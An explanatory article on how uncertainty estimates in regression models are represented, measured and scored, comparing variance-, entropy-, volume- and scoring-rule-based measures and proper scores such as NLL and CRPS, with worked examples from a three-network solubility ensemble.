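# How predictive uncertainty is evaluated in regression, and how the methods could be made comparable

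## What is being tested when a regression model reports its uncertainty?

Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as the price of a house, the output of a power station or the amount of a drug that dissolves in a litre of water. A regression model learns from past cases where both the inputs and the number are known, then predicts the number for new inputs. Many models return only this prediction, but some also report how far off it may be. The study of such reports is called uncertainty quantification. It is most developed for classification, where a model chooses from a fixed list of labels, and much of that work does not carry over to regression.

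A model's reported uncertainty is itself a prediction, and it can be wrong. For example, a model might predict that a new compound's solubility in water is 10 milligrams per litre (mg/L). A chemist may pay for a laboratory measurement if the margin around that figure is wide, and skip it if the margin is narrow. Margins that are too narrow therefore let bad compounds go forward unmeasured, while margins that are too wide for every compound lead the chemist to measure everything, so the model saves no work.

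### Five forms of output

The simplest way to report uncertainty is a prediction interval, which gives a range and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it, such as 6.4 to 13.6 mg/L at 90%. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) distinguishes this from a confidence interval, which should contain the true value of the underlying function rather than a noisy observation of it.

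A predictive distribution is the whole probability distribution that a model gives for the unknown target at one input, so it contains more information than a single interval. A Gaussian (bell curve) with mean 10 and variance 4.67, for example, implies the interval above and an interval at every other level. It also implies a chance of about 1% that the solubility is below 5 mg/L.

An ensemble is a group of models that all predict the same target. In a deep ensemble, the most common kind, the members are neural networks that start training from different random weights. Suppose three such networks each return a Gaussian for the compound:

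| Network | Mean (mg/L) | Variance | Central 90% interval | Probability of a value below 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 1 | 6.4 to 9.6 | 0.98 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 8.4 to 11.6 | 0.50 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 8.7 to 15.3 | 0.16 |

Averaging the three curves gives a single predictive distribution again. The usual shortcut, described in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026), is to replace the averaged curve with one Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For these three networks, that Gaussian has mean 10 and variance 4.67.

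A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over predictive distributions. The ensemble is a crude example that puts a weight of one third on each of three Gaussians. Deep evidential regression produces a smooth version from a single network, whose four outputs determine a joint distribution over the mean and variance of the Gaussian.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually convex, that are all plausible, without weights to indicate which are more likely. Wang and colleagues sketch how to build one from an ensemble by taking every weighted mixture of the members' Gaussians. For the compound, the probability of a value below 10 mg/L then ranges from 0.16 to 0.98, while the plain average of the ensemble gives 0.55. Repeating this at every threshold gives lower and upper bounds on the cumulative distribution function, together called a p-box.

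Credal sets can also produce intervals. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) takes the lowest of the plausible lower limits and the highest of the plausible upper limits. For these three networks, that gives 6.4 to 15.3 mg/L at the 90% level, compared with an upper limit of 13.6 mg/L for the single Gaussian. The method then widens or narrows the range by a constant computed from held-out data, so that the final interval covers the intended share of outcomes on average.

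### Noise and ignorance

The three networks' predictions show uncertainty in two ways, through the width of each Gaussian and the differences between the Gaussians. Researchers usually associate the width with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome and would remain however much data one collected. They associate the differences with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge about the conditional distribution (the true distribution of the target at that input) and which more data could reduce. Total uncertainty combines the two.

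Solubility data can be very noisy. Laboratories that measure the same compound get different results, partly because they differ in equilibration time, temperature control and analytical technique. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a paper on solubility prediction, reviews such comparisons and puts the noise at 0.6 to 0.8 units on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of roughly four to six. The widths in the table are much more regular than real data would give. The noise also varies with the input. In *SC3* (2026), a benchmark for solubility in many solvents, independent measurements differ most in water. In dimethylformamide they differ by only 0.029 logarithmic units on average, though that figure comes from only ten dissolved compounds.

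The distinction between noise and ignorance is less clear than the definitions suggest. *SC3* treats the disagreement between laboratories as an irreducible lower bound on the error, while *DISSOLVR* treats its own figure as an upper bound on the noise. Both readings are defensible. A model that is given only the compound and the solvent must count differences in protocol as noise, but a model that is also given the protocol can learn to predict part of that variation. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention and not a property of the data.

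In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) find that researchers broadly agree on how to define aleatoric uncertainty but agree much less on epistemic uncertainty. Some define epistemic uncertainty as the spread among plausible models, and others as the extra error that the deployed model makes compared with the best possible prediction. The same model can score low under one definition and high under the other.

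### From a representation to a number

Every output in the list is a representation of uncertainty. A chemist ranking two thousand compounds needs a single number for each. An uncertainty measure is a rule that computes this number from the representation, for total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. In *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) insist on distinguishing the representation from the measure. This distinction matters for testing because a method's poor results may come from the networks or from the formula applied to their output.

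The most natural measure for numbers is the variance. Imagine drawing a value from the ensemble in two steps, by picking a network at random and then sampling from its Gaussian. The distance from the drawn value to the overall mean is the distance to the chosen network's mean plus the distance from that mean to the overall one. Square this sum and average over many draws. The cross term vanishes, because within each network the deviations average to zero, and what remains is the law of total variance:

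total variance = mean of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The mean of the variances serves as the aleatoric part and the variance of the means as the epistemic part. For the compound:

- Aleatoric: (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2
- Epistemic: the overall mean is 10, so ((8 − 10)² + (10 − 10)² + (12 − 10)²) / 3 = 8/3 ≈ 2.67
- Total: 2 + 2.67 = 4.67

Some statistical software divides by two instead of three in the epistemic term by default, which would give 4. With ensembles this small, a choice like this can change a comparison between papers.

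A measure also discards information. For deep evidential regression, Bülte and colleagues give the aleatoric part as β/(α − 1) and the epistemic part as β/(υ(α − 1)), where α, β and υ are three of the network's four outputs. Setting α = 3, β = 4 and υ = 0.75 gives 2 and 2.67 again, so a smooth second-order distribution gets the same values as a set of three spikes. Other measures, including those based on entropy, would give different values for the same ensemble.

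The 2.67 labelled "epistemic" is the disagreement among three networks. Wang and colleagues object that in an ordinary deep ensemble this disagreement mainly reflects the random starting weights, and three networks with the same blind spot would agree closely on a wrong answer. The label therefore also doesn't guarantee that the number measures what the model does not know, which has to be tested empirically.

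### Three properties to test

One property is fit, or whether the predictive distribution matches the outcomes. Ideally, the predictive distribution F equals the true distribution G, in the notation of *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a paper on software for scoring forecasts.

Calibration is the weaker requirement that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If a model issues 90% intervals for a thousand compounds, about 900 of the measured values should fall inside. A model could meet this requirement almost perfectly by ignoring the compound and always returning the distribution of all solubilities in the database. Its predictions would not be sharp, however. Sharpness refers to how narrow the predictive distributions or intervals are, regardless of the outcomes. Sharpness alone doesn't show that a model is good either, since any model can issue narrow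 intervals. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adopts the standard principle from the forecasting literature, which is to seek the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Scoring rules combine calibration and sharpness in one number, a penalty assigned to the predictive distribution once the outcome is known.

The remaining property is ranking, which is whether the model reports higher uncertainty for its less reliable predictions. A chemist with money for fifty measurements wants to pick the fifty compounds on which the model is least reliable. The scale of the uncertainty doesn't matter for this choice, so a model whose variances are all ten times too large can still rank the compounds perfectly, even though its intervals are badly calibrated. A model that gives every compound the same margin may be calibrated on average, but it provides no ranking.

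### One outcome per input

An ordinary test set does not show any of these properties directly, because it contains only one outcome for each input. The true distribution at that input is unknown, so F and G cannot be compared. Suppose the laboratory measures the compound at 11 mg/L. That value is one standard deviation above network B's mean and half a standard deviation below network C's, but we cannot tell from it which network's distribution has the right width.

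Observed frequencies have the same problem. At a single input, the outcome either falls inside the interval or does not, so the observed frequency is 0 or 1 whatever the true probability. Testers therefore pool outcomes across many inputs, which lets errors cancel. Sluijterman and colleagues give an example in which the noise changes with the input, but the model assumes a constant noise level that is correct on average. Its 68% intervals contained 65% of the points, which most people would accept, even though the intervals were too wide in some regions and too narrow in others.

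Ranking is hard to test because each error is a single random draw. By chance, a model can make a large error on a noisy but well-understood compound, or a small one on a compound about which it has learned nothing. The split into noise and ignorance is even harder to check. A model that reports an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 3.67 for the compound has the same total variance as the ensemble above, so a test that uses only the total cannot distinguish the two.

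There are ways around this, but each has limitations. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates what cannot be observed by training a classifier to predict from the input whether the outcome will fall inside its interval. If the classifier predicts better than a constant guess at the intended rate, coverage must vary from input to input. If it does not, the evidence is weaker, since a weak classifier would also fail. Another approach is to simulate outcomes. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) draws 1,000 outcomes for every synthetic test input, but on real data it falls back on coverage within groups. Wizgall and colleagues keep real inputs and generate artificial targets for them, so the correct uncertainty can be computed.

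The most direct remedy is to use repeated observations, where they exist. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses datasets in which many people labelled the same item, such as the photographs of CIFAR-10H, and uses the spread of their answers to approximate the true distribution. Some compounds similarly have solubility measurements from several laboratories. House prices have no such repeats, because a house sells only once at a given moment.

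### How regression lags behind

Regression lags behind classification more because people have done less work on it than because of the one-outcome problem, which classifiers face too. Formal study of the measures came late. Bülte and colleagues note that most axiomatic work, which lays down properties that a good measure must have, concerns classification, and Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, say the same of the theory that derives measures from scoring rules. There is also less agreement on metrics. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, contrast the one dominant calibration error of classification with a regression literature that "lacks consensus", and when they compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets, the metrics often contradicted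 each other. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, see no standardised evaluation protocol anywhere in the field, but classification at least has customary benchmarks, and their own comparisons of abstention and of the detection of unfamiliar inputs use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The gap is narrowing, as Wizgall and colleagues have tested 17 methods on regression tasks with known uncertainty, and Fishkov and colleagues have proposed and tested families of new measures. It remains widest for set-valued predictions. Wang and colleagues confine regression to an appendix of their paper on credal ensembles, where they call credal methods for regression "less mature" and point to the shortage of studies on measures and evaluation protocols. There is still no common test for deciding whether the range from 0.16 to 0.98 or the single figure of 0.55 served the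 chemist better.

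## Why do measures of uncertainty built for classifiers not carry over to numbers?

Hofman and colleagues call two families of uncertainty measures standard. One comes from classification and splits entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The other splits variance in the same way and is more common in regression. Researchers also apply the entropy split to regression, but it depends on properties that only a finite set of labels has.

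### Entropy over a finite list

Suppose a classifier sorts compounds into three solubility classes: low, medium and high. Its output is three probabilities that add up to one. All such triples together form a triangle, and for K classes the corresponding shape is called a simplex. Its corners are the predictions that give one class a probability of 1, and its centre is the prediction that gives every class the same probability. Shannon entropy assigns each point a number:

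H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy is 0 at every corner and reaches its maximum, log K, at the centre. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10 nats. A value of 1.10 therefore means that a three-class model assigns equal probability to all three, whatever the classes are.

For an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty, and the average of the members' entropies is the aleatoric part. The difference, called the mutual information, is the epistemic part. It is zero when all members agree, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes.

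These bounds make the measure look safe, but in 2023 Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found incoherencies in it and questioned whether total uncertainty should be a simple sum at all. Their work started a line of research that lays down axioms and checks each measure against them. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) restates the main ones for epistemic uncertainty:

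- It is never negative.
- It is zero exactly when the second-order distribution puts all its weight on one prediction.
- It is highest when the second-order distribution is uniform over the simplex.
- It rises when the members move apart while their average stays put (a mean-preserving spread).
- It stays the same when all members move by the same amount (a location shift).

Mutual information fails the requirement that a uniform second-order distribution receive the highest uncertainty. With two classes, the uniform distribution gives 0.19 nats, while an ensemble of two members, each certain of a different label, gives 0.69 nats.

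Mutual information also fails the requirement about location shifts. If two members give a label probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their mutual information is 0.020 nats. If both probabilities fall by 0.3, to 0.1 and 0.3, it rises to 0.032, although the gap between the members has not changed. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this increase counterintuitive, because moving from the centre towards the boundary should, if anything, lower the uncertainty. The variance-based measures in that paper meet the location-shift requirement, but they too fail the one about the uniform distribution. According to Fishkov and colleagues, no existing measure seems to satisfy all the axioms proposed for classification.

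### What changes for a number

A solubility in mg/L can take infinitely many values, so the possible distributions over them do not form a finite-dimensional simplex. The set of all distributions over the real line has infinitely many dimensions, so it is hard to define a second-order distribution on it directly. Bülte and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing a family of distributions, such as the Gaussians, and placing the second-order distribution on its parameters, which for a Gaussian are the mean and the variance.

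Uncertainty also has no maximum when the predicted number can take any value on the real line. No uniform distribution exists on an unbounded line, and for every Gaussian there is a wider one. The axiom that assigns the highest uncertainty to the uniform distribution therefore has no direct counterpart, and we cannot read an uncertainty value as a fraction of the maximum.

The natural replacement for Shannon entropy is differential entropy, which uses the density p(y) in place of the probabilities:

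h(p) = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy

The differential entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is ½ log(2πeσ²). It can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. It also depends on the unit of measurement. If a Gaussian forecast of a river's level has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, its differential entropy is −0.88 nats. In centimetres, the same forecast has a standard deviation of 10 and a differential entropy of 3.72 nats. The change of unit alone adds log 100, or 4.61 nats. Any Gaussian has negative differential entropy when its standard deviation is below 0.242 in the chosen unit.

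Bülte and colleagues point out that adding a constant cannot fix this, because differential entropy has no lower limit. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that the entropy split and the variance split are both versions of the law of total variance, in two different geometries, but it adds that an entropy term that can be negative is not a variance.

Variance also depends on units. For the river, a variance of 0.01 square metres becomes 100 square centimetres, so the number is 10,000 times larger. But variance stays positive, and the ratio of epistemic to total variance does not change. Mutual information does not change either, because changing the unit adds the same constant to the total entropy and the aleatoric entropy, and the constant cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

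For the ensemble of three solubility networks, A, B and C, the entropy of their average in mg/L is about 2.15 nats, of which 1.65 is aleatoric and 0.50 epistemic. Changing the units to g/L leaves the epistemic part at 0.50 but lowers the aleatoric part to −5.26 and the total to −4.76, so the epistemic part is greater than the total it is supposed to be part of.

The choice of unit matters when someone averages uncertainty values over several datasets or sets one threshold for all of them. For example, an average over solubilities and house prices would mostly reflect the house prices. The unit doesn't matter to a chemist who only wants to rank compounds within one database, because changing it leaves the order the same under both measures.

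Mutual information also has a ceiling in regression, though a less meaningful one. For an ensemble of M members it cannot exceed log M, because it measures how much an outcome reveals about which member produced it. For three networks the limit is 1.10 nats. Mutual information would already be at this limit if the networks' means were 0, 100 and 200 mg/L, and it would stay there if they were 0, 1,000 and 2,000 mg/L, although the epistemic variance would be a hundred times larger. With few ensemble members, mutual information therefore cannot distinguish very large disagreements from one another.

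### Axioms for regression

Bülte and colleagues adapted the classification axioms to numbers in a 2025 preprint. It assumes that the predictive distribution belongs to an exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian, Poisson and gamma distributions. The conference version that Bülte and colleagues published in 2026 replaces this assumption with a more general parametric formulation. The preprint's results for the two families of measures are as follows:

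| Requirement | Variance-based | Entropy-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative | Satisfied | Satisfied for epistemic only |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero only when all weight is on one distribution | Violated | Satisfied |
| Epistemic uncertainty follows the order of second-order distributions by variance | Satisfied if the mean is linear in a parameter, as for the Gaussian | Lower bound satisfied, upper bound violated |
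| Aleatoric uncertainty follows the same kind of order among predictive distributions | Satisfied | Satisfied for many families, including the Gaussian |
| Epistemic and total uncertainty rise under a mean-preserving spread | Can stay the same | Total can stay the same |
| Epistemic uncertainty ignores location shifts | Satisfied if the mean is linear in a parameter | Violated |

The main weakness of variance is that its epistemic part depends only on the predicted means. Suppose two networks both predict 10 mg/L, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 4. Their noise estimates differ by a factor of four, but their means are the same, so the epistemic part is zero and would stay zero however much the two variances differed.

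Entropy does reflect this disagreement, but it also changes under location shifts. Suppose a Gaussian has a known mean and a variance that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The preprint's formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.0226 nats. If the range moves to between 4 and 5, which is just as wide, the value drops to 0.0010. Bülte and colleagues regard this as a fault, because the agent knows no more about the variance than before.

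That verdict is open to doubt. The end points 0.5 and 1.5 differ by a factor of three, while 4 and 5 differ by a factor of only 1.25, so it is reasonable to call the second case a smaller disagreement about noise. The axiom uses absolute differences in the variance. If it instead required the measure to stay the same when every variance is multiplied by the same factor, entropy would satisfy it in this example. Whether a change counts as a shift depends on whether one describes the noise by its variance, its standard deviation or the logarithm of either.

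Another entry in the table depends on a shortcut. The preprint sets total entropy equal to the entropy of the distribution at the averaged parameters. In classification this equals the entropy of the averaged distribution, because the parameters are the probabilities. For Gaussians the two can differ. Two networks that both predict a mean of 10 with variance 1 have a total entropy of 1.42 nats. If their means move to 8 and 12, the averaged parameters are still 10 and 1, so the shortcut gives 1.42 again. The averaged distribution now has two peaks, and its entropy rises to 2.05. The preprint's finding that total entropy can stay unchanged under a mean-preserving spread follows from the shortcut, and in this example it does not hold for the averaged distribution.

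### Ordering distributions by volume

A more basic objection is to how the axioms order distributions. They require more spread-out distributions to receive higher values, and Bülte and colleagues use variance to decide which distributions are more spread out. Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, call this circular, since a test that ranks distributions by variance all but guarantees that variance passes. They add that variance cannot order every distribution. For example, some Cauchy distributions are plainly more concentrated than others, but their tails are so heavy that their variance is undefined.

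Their replacement is an operation called levelling, which moves probability from a region of high density to one of lower density, up to the point where the two densities are equal. The resulting distribution counts as more uncertain than the original. Two distributions count as equally spread if, for every threshold, the regions where their densities exceed it have the same size.

The measure that goes with this order is the size of the highest-density region, which is the smallest set of values that holds a given share of the probability. For a Gaussian, the 90% region is the central interval, which is 3.29σ wide, so its width is 3.3 mg/L for network A and 6.6 mg/L for network C. For a distribution with two separate peaks, the region can split into two intervals and leave out the unlikely values in between. Goring and colleagues also define an integrated volume, which averages the size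 over all probability levels, so there is no need to choose one. For a Gaussian, it equals about 1.6σ.

These volumes can't be negative, and they are less sensitive than entropy to small changes in the far tails. They also suit users who predict the mode, the single most likely value, instead of the mean, which in a skewed distribution may fall where outcomes are rare. Goring and colleagues cite a proof that no penalty always makes the mode the best prediction, so measures derived from a penalty cannot be designed for these users.

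In this framework, aleatoric uncertainty is the volume of the true conditional distribution, and epistemic uncertainty is the volume of the second-order distribution, measured in parameter space. Total uncertainty is the aleatoric volume multiplied by a factor that equals 1 when the model's predictive distribution matches the true one within the chosen regions and grows without limit as the two diverge.

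Goring and colleagues prove that their aleatoric and epistemic measures satisfy their version of all six axioms, if a mean-preserving spread is allowed to leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Their total measure violates the axiom on mean-preserving spreads, even in this weak form. They defend the violation by arguing that widening an overconfident model's beliefs can bring its predictions closer to the truth, and that total uncertainty should then fall. This argument is sound for a measure of how wrong the model is, but a user who wants to know how uncertain the model is may still prefer a total that rises.

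The circularity objection also applies in part to this proposal. If two distributions count as equally spread under levelling, their highest-density regions automatically have equal volumes at every probability level, so the order favours volume much as the earlier one favoured variance. Goring and colleagues anticipate this objection and show that equal spread can also be stated as equal distance from uniformity, under a broad class of distance measures. This makes the definition less arbitrary, but those measures also compare densities and do not account for how far apart the values are.

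Ignoring the distances between outcomes can be a serious omission when the outcomes are numbers. Imagine that a compound's solubility is equally likely to be near 8 or near 16 mg/L, with a standard deviation of 1 around each value. The 90% region consists of two intervals with a total width of 6.6 mg/L. If the upper peak moves from 16 to 80, the width and the entropy stay the same, while the variance rises from 17 to 1,297. Anyone whose losses grow with the size of the error is worse off in the second case. Bülte and colleagues themselves suggest new axioms that would take account of distances between outcomes.

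The volume measures are also harder to apply to ordinary ensembles. The theory excludes second-order distributions that put their weight on isolated points, such as the one formed by an ensemble of three networks. Users would first need to smooth the points into a density. The aleatoric and total measures also depend on the true distribution, which users must estimate except in simulations.

### Measures derived from a penalty

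Fishkov and colleagues start instead from the error that a model can expect to make. A scoring rule is proper if its expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. If the true distribution is P and the model predicts P̂, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

expected penalty = Bayes risk + excess risk

The Bayes risk is the expected penalty for predicting P itself. It does not depend on the model, so it serves as the aleatoric part. The excess risk is the additional expected penalty for predicting P̂ instead, and it serves as the epistemic part. Each scoring rule produces its own pair of measures. Squared error gives the variance-based measures, and the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the outcome, gives the entropy-based ones.

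Because P is unknown, the ensemble has to stand in for it. One can treat each member in turn as the truth and average the results, use the averaged distribution of the whole ensemble, or replace it with a single Gaussian. The same options exist for the prediction P̂, which makes nine combinations. If every member takes a turn in both roles, the formulas for Gaussian members with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ are short:

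- Squared error, aleatoric: the mean of the σᵢ².
- Squared error, epistemic: twice the variance of the μᵢ.
- CRPS, aleatoric: the mean of the σᵢ, divided by √π.
- CRPS, epistemic: the average over all pairs of members of Aᵢⱼ − (σᵢ + σⱼ)/√π, where Aᵢⱼ is the expected absolute difference between a draw from member i and a draw from member j.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step function at the observed value, integrated over all values. It has the same unit as the target.

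For the three solubility networks these formulas give epistemic values of 5.33 for squared error and 0.91 for the CRPS. If the averaged ensemble makes the prediction and only the truth varies, both values are halved, and squared error returns the 2.67 of the law of total variance. The table uses this second convention for all three scores:

| Scoring rule | Unit | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total | Epistemic share |
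| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | (mg/L)² | 2.00 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 57% |
| CRPS | mg/L | 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.21 | 38% |
| Logarithmic | nats | 1.65 | 0.50 | 2.15 | Depends on the unit |

Most of the uncertainty is epistemic (due to ignorance) under squared error, but due to noise under the CRPS. The ensemble is the same in both rows, so saying that "most of this model's uncertainty is epistemic" means little without naming the measure.

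The choice among the nine combinations can also matter. A factor of two does not change a ranking, but for the logarithmic score, the version in which every member takes both roles gives 2.08 nats instead of 0.50. This version also divides by each member's variance, so one overconfident network can dominate it. If network A reported a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the value would rise to about 140, while mutual information would stay below 1.10.

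Fishkov and colleagues also checked how the measures respond to controlled changes in a second-order distribution. When they raised all the predicted variances by the same amount, the epistemic measures based on squared error stayed constant, but nearly all those based on the other scoring rules fell. The CRPS is therefore also sensitive to location shifts, which Bülte and colleagues criticised in entropy.

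Kernel scores extend this approach to a family of measures. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two outcomes are, and each kernel defines a scoring rule. Gruber (2025) explains in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* that such a score is equivalent to the maximum mean discrepancy, up to a constant that depends only on the target. The maximum mean discrepancy is a common distance between distributions that can be estimated from samples alone.

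In the resulting measures, total uncertainty is half the average dissimilarity between two outcomes drawn from the averaged ensemble. The aleatoric part is the same quantity when both outcomes are drawn from the same randomly chosen member, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two. Measuring dissimilarity by squared distance gives the variance-based measures, and absolute distance gives those of the CRPS. With a Gaussian kernel, dissimilarity levels off, so outcomes farther apart than a chosen distance all count as about equally different.

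Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, prove how the kernel's properties determine the measure's behaviour, such as its sensitivity to the tails. Rare extreme outcomes have a large influence if the kernel is squared distance, but little if the kernel levels off. However, a measure whose kernel levelled off at a few mg/L would barely distinguish an upper peak at 16 mg/L from one at 80 mg/L. Different kernels also led to different trade-offs in their experiments, so users of this family have to choose a kernel where they previously had to choose a measure.

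### What axioms can settle

*Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (2025) describes two ways of evaluating epistemic uncertainty, through axioms and through performance on practical tasks. Axioms can establish facts about a formula that hold for every dataset, so no experiment is needed to know that epistemic variance does not capture disagreement about noise, or that differential entropy can be negative. Users can learn from such results which questions a measure cannot be used to answer.

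The axioms do not specify how serious a violation is. For example, negative entropy makes a ratio meaningless but does not affect a ranking. The axioms also contain judgments, such as whether distance between outcomes should count, that depend on what the uncertainty is for. It is still unknown whether any measure satisfies all the axioms of Bülte and colleagues.

Axioms also take the second-order distribution as given, so only a comparison with outcomes can reveal an error that all the networks share. Experiments can also show when the choice of formula makes little practical difference. When Fishkov and colleagues ranked the same test inputs by different measures, the measures mostly gave very similar rankings for total and for aleatoric uncertainty, but the rankings for epistemic uncertainty varied considerably.

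## How is a predicted distribution scored against one observed value?

Testers compare predictions with outcomes by giving each prediction a penalty once the outcome is known. For classifiers, the usual penalties are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the sum of (pₖ − oₖ)² over all classes, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and oₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true class.

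Suppose a model predicts that a compound's solubility is low, medium or high with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the solubility turns out to be medium. The prediction's Brier score is 0.14 and its log score is 0.36. A perfect prediction scores 0 on both. A model that gives each class a probability of one third has a Brier score of 0.67 and a log score of 1.10 on any three-class dataset. These fixed points, which scores for numerical predictions lack, make a Brier score of 0.14 easy to interpret, although some datasets are harder than others.

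### Five scores for numbers

In the formulas below, p is the predicted density, F is the predicted cumulative distribution function and y is the observed value. X and X′ are independent draws from the predictive distribution, and E is an average over such draws. Lower scores are better.

- Negative log-likelihood (NLL): −log p(y)
- CRPS: ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, which equals E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|
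- Quadratic score: ∫ p(x)² dx − 2p(y)
- Energy score: E|X − y|ᵝ − ½ E|X − X′|ᵝ, for a chosen β between 0 and 2
- Interval score: (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval), for an interval from l to u at level 1 − α

The NLL is the log score with a density in place of a probability. The energy score equals the CRPS when β is 1, and it also works for predictions of several numbers at once. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ, and let φ and Φ be the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Then:

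NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + z²/2

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

If the laboratory measures the compound at 11 mg/L, the three solubility networks score as follows:

| Network | NLL | CRPS | Quadratic | Interval (90%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (mean 8, variance 1) | 5.42 | 2.44 | 0.27 | 30.4 |
| B (mean 10, variance 1) | 1.42 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 3.3 |
| C (mean 12, variance 4) | 1.74 | 0.66 | −0.21 | 6.6 |

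Network A does worst on every score. B does better than C on three of the four, but C does slightly better on the quadratic score. One outcome isn't enough to choose between the networks, so testers average the penalties over a test set.

### Why these scores reward the true distribution

A score is a poor basis for ranking models if some other forecast can have a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a score proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the expected penalty of forecast P when outcomes come from Q. The score is strictly proper if Q is the only forecast that minimizes the expected penalty.

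To see why the CRPS is proper, take a single threshold, such as 10 mg/L, and let q be the true probability of a value at or below it. A model that reports r instead pays (1 − r)² with probability q and r² with probability 1 − q. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on r, and (r − q)² is zero only when r equals q, so the expected score is lowest when r equals q. This score is the Brier score for one yes-or-no event. The CRPS integrates it over all thresholds, so the expected CRPS is lowest when the predicted probability is right at every threshold.

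A similar argument works for the interval score. Raising the upper limit by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α times that amount whenever the outcome lies above the limit. The two effects cancel on average when the outcome has probability α/2 of lying above the limit, as it should for a central interval.

Small changes to a formula can make a score improper. For example, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) point out in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the quadratic score is improper without its integral. If outcomes follow a standard Gaussian, the correct forecast has an average density of 0.28 at the outcome. A narrower Gaussian with the same mean has a higher average, which approaches 0.40 as the forecast shrinks to a spike. A score based on density alone would therefore reward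 overconfidence.

A score that is proper but not strictly proper can rate a wrong distribution as highly as the true one. The squared error of the predicted mean is an example, because every distribution with the right mean reaches the minimum expected score. Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Metrics Mislead*, simulated a task in which a model receives the noisy square of a number between −5 and 5 and has to predict the number. The positive and negative roots are equally likely. A network trained on squared error predicted 0 every time and had a mean CRPS of 2.49. A normalizing flow, a type of network that can represent two separate peaks, had a mean CRPS of 1.29. When they averaged the flow's samples into a single prediction, its root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 2.88, the same as the other network's, so the RMSE of the means did not show that only the flow represented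 both peaks.

### What each score responds to

The NLL depends only on the predicted density at the observed value, a property called locality. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* describes the log score as effectively the only proper score with this property. The NLL also penalizes unlikely outcomes heavily. For a Gaussian, it grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and the mean, and it is infinite for any model that gave the outcome a density of zero. According to Buchweitz and colleagues, supporters of the infinite penalty argue that it makes forecasters consider every possible event, while opponents object that forecasters must assign tiny probabilities somewhat arbitrarily to avoid it.

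The CRPS takes account of distance, so placing probability near the outcome improves the score. For a Gaussian, the CRPS grows linearly as the outcome moves away from the predicted mean, while the NLL grows quadratically. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, caution that this contrast depends on the predicted distribution. With a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, both scores grow linearly.

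The CRPS can penalise a predicted distribution only mildly for having the wrong shape. Baattrup and colleagues also trained a network that could only return a single Gaussian. On their task the best such Gaussian is centred on 0, where outcomes are rare for most inputs. Its mean CRPS was 1.51, only 17% worse than the flow's.

The quadratic score combines the density at the outcome with how peaked the distribution is overall. It does not directly measure how far the prediction was from the outcome. Once the density at the outcome is close to zero, moving the outcome further away barely changes the score, so one extreme value has only a limited effect.

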